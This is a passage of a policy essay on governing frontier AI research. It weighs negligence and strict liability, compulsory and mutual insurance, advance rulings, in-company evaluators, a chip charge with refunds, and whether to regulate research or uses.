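Weil objects that courts considering negligence look at precautions and seldom ask whether anyone should have undertaken the activity at all. A court will ask whether a driver was drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. Ramakrishnan answers that courts can and do find it negligent to sell a product that is too dangerous, such as a drug that nobody should take. He seems right about the law as written, but it is less certain that a jury would find a developer negligent for releasing a model after following every standard industry practice.

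Ramakrishnan's most worrying objection applies to both kinds of liability. A company that investigates its model's dangers creates evidence for the people who may later sue it, so it has a reason not to look. Frontier companies know far more about their models than anyone else, and governments depend on them to find the risks. He therefore concludes that the law must require companies to investigate in advance, with independent parties checking that they do. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) had already given liability a supporting role, partly because courts can take years to decide a case and victims may not know that AI was involved.

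Weil concedes that his plan works only if smaller accidents come before the catastrophe, or if companies at least expect them to. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), he also worries that companies might eliminate the failures people can sue over without reducing the catastrophic risk.

Liability also doesn't reach very indirect harm, and this limit matters more for research. Weil considers a case in which Meta publishes a model, Chinese laboratories learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a system that hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for that. The university group's optimizer would also do harm indirectly, through other developers' models, so the group would probably never owe anything.

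Liability laws also need definitions if they treat some developers more strictly than others. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would impose strict liability if a model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, caused $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. The bill would cover only general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less, so victims of a disaster involving one of them might have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

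Replacing the compute threshold with a phrase like "abnormally dangerous capability" wouldn't remove the problem. A model that can attack a power grid unaided would presumably qualify. Ramakrishnan asks whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated software would too, and then whether one that finds them only in simple software would. He sees no way to draw the line except by judging how much harm each model is likely to do.

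### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance, with more cover for more dangerous capabilities. A cautious insurer would then examine the risk before release, and a developer that underestimated the danger would still have to pay the insurer's price. Legislators would have to decide how much cover each capability required, but the insurer would judge the individual system. In a response to the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models*, Weil and Arnold (2025) add that insurance probably won't work without liability, since a company that owes nothing for the harm it causes has little to insure.

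This insurance may not be available. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses damages of about $20 billion, a fiftieth of the catastrophe in Weil's example, as a practical test because insurers could feasibly cover most or all of it. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Insurers are also withdrawing from smaller risks. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions for AI are spreading through general and professional liability policies.

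If no insurer will sell the required policy, compulsory insurance becomes a ban and stops the 49 harmless projects along with the nine dangerous ones. Weil accepts that a developer without insurance or enough capital could not release its system. That may be reasonable for a frontier model, but a small laboratory could be blocked merely because insurers found it too expensive to assess.

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani (2026) proposes that frontier companies form a mutual insurer, which would enforce standards and review incidents. The members would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer and would have money at stake. But there are only a few of them, they use similar methods, and a single disaster could exhaust the insurer's funds.

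### Living with an uncertain definition

A government that needs rules in advance could let researchers ask whether a project is covered before they start. The US Commerce Department does something similar for exporters who don't know how its rules classify their technology. If 200 of the 1,000 projects asked, and each answer took an expert two weeks, the government would need about nine full-time experts. Employing them would be cheap, but it might be hard to find nine people who understand frontier research and don't work for a frontier company.

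An advance ruling protects an honest researcher from a vague law, but it is only as reliable as the project description it is based on. The interpretability team would probably get a favourable ruling. That ruling would need to lapse when the project changed, as approvals under the American biology policy effectively do. Otherwise it would also protect the team's later capabilities result.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that private bodies authorized by the government certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies certainty, but if a certifier was too lenient, some victims would lose the right to sue.

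Evaluators inside companies, as AB 1 and the SAFE AI draft propose, could correct errors faster than an office that reads applications, because they could look at the code and clear a harmless project in days. Ten evaluators in each of five companies, at $500,000 per evaluator, would cost $25 million a year, which is small beside the billions those companies spend on research. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at American power plants since the late 1970s, though that industry has settled safety standards.

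Testing organizations will probably find independence harder to secure than money. Ramakrishnan observes that former employees of the frontier companies founded many of the leading ones, and he supposes that many of these founders still own shares in those companies. The organizations also depend on the companies for access to models, which discourages criticism. A legal right of entry would end that dependence, but it would not help with a dangerous project outside the companies, such as one in a university.

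A government could instead charge everyone who buys advanced chips and refund those who prove a harmless use. American farmers can already reclaim the federal tax on fuel for farm machinery in this way. With a 20% charge on a $30,000 chip, a company buying 32,000 chips for a large training run would pay $192 million. A hospital buying 100 chips would pay $600,000, and if its cost of capital is 10% a year, waiting a year for the refund would cost it $60,000.

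The main advantage of a refund system is that a secret project has to pay, because it can't claim a refund without revealing itself. The main drawback is the administrative work. Under a reporting duty, officials would hear from the 58 flagged projects, but under this system they would probably receive claims from nearly all 1,000. They would still have to define a harmless use, and companies would have the same reason to relabel their work as under a tax. Fuel is also easier to track than computing, since a farmer burns it once, while a chip can be used to forecast the weather one month and train a language model the next. Refunds have no comparable record in AI research.

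### Whether to regulate research at all

Some people conclude from these difficulties that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave research alone. *Regulating AI Requires First Knowing Its Boundaries*, an opinion article in Government Technology, argues that nobody can measure whether a large model will do more harm than good. Officials can more easily identify and punish a harmful use, such as spreading disinformation with fake videos.

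*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same model can write a children's story or screen job applicants, and that the risks of these uses have little in common. A rule for the model therefore has to rely on technical features such as compute, which makes it "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". Relying on technical features also encourages evasion. When European law restricted crops altered with recombinant DNA, seed producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead, with risks that may be as great or greater.

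But Wang and colleagues don't rule out technical rules. They would allow one under three conditions: regulating uses is impractical; the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits exceed its costs. They think catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics can justify acting before the harm occurs, as governments do with nuclear safety. The university group's optimizer meets the first condition, because the group doesn't use it for anything harmful, but it is much less clear that it meets the other two.

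The opposing view is that all law draws somewhat arbitrary lines. People don't suddenly become fit to vote at eighteen, but a voting age works better than examining every citizen's judgment. A legislature that waits for a perfect definition has in effect chosen a test that flags nothing, which burdens no harmless projects but misses all ten dangerous ones.

The strength of this argument depends on the instrument. Suppose 1,000 new projects start each year and a better definition is two years away. Acting now would flag about 100 harmless projects and 18 dangerous ones in that time. With a reporting duty, waiting would save the harmless projects only about $5 million, which is too little to justify not knowing about the 18 dangerous ones. With a ban, waiting would preserve research worth about $3 billion. A hasty law might also be hard to correct, as the long duration of the supercomputer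 export controls suggests.

The two positions overlap. A company that has its newest model design the next one is using AI, so a law that regulates only uses of AI could cover it. SB 27's waiting period restricts this practice. A law limited to uses would still not cover researchers who find a dangerous method without using AI.

Wang and colleagues suggest protecting the later steps in making biological weapons. Someone with the design for a virus still needs materials and a laboratory, and governments can screen orders and license the people who handle dangerous agents. Similarly, a developer with a new training method still needs thousands of chips to use it on a frontier model. But unregulated research could gradually weaken that barrier, which is why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research as well as training runs.
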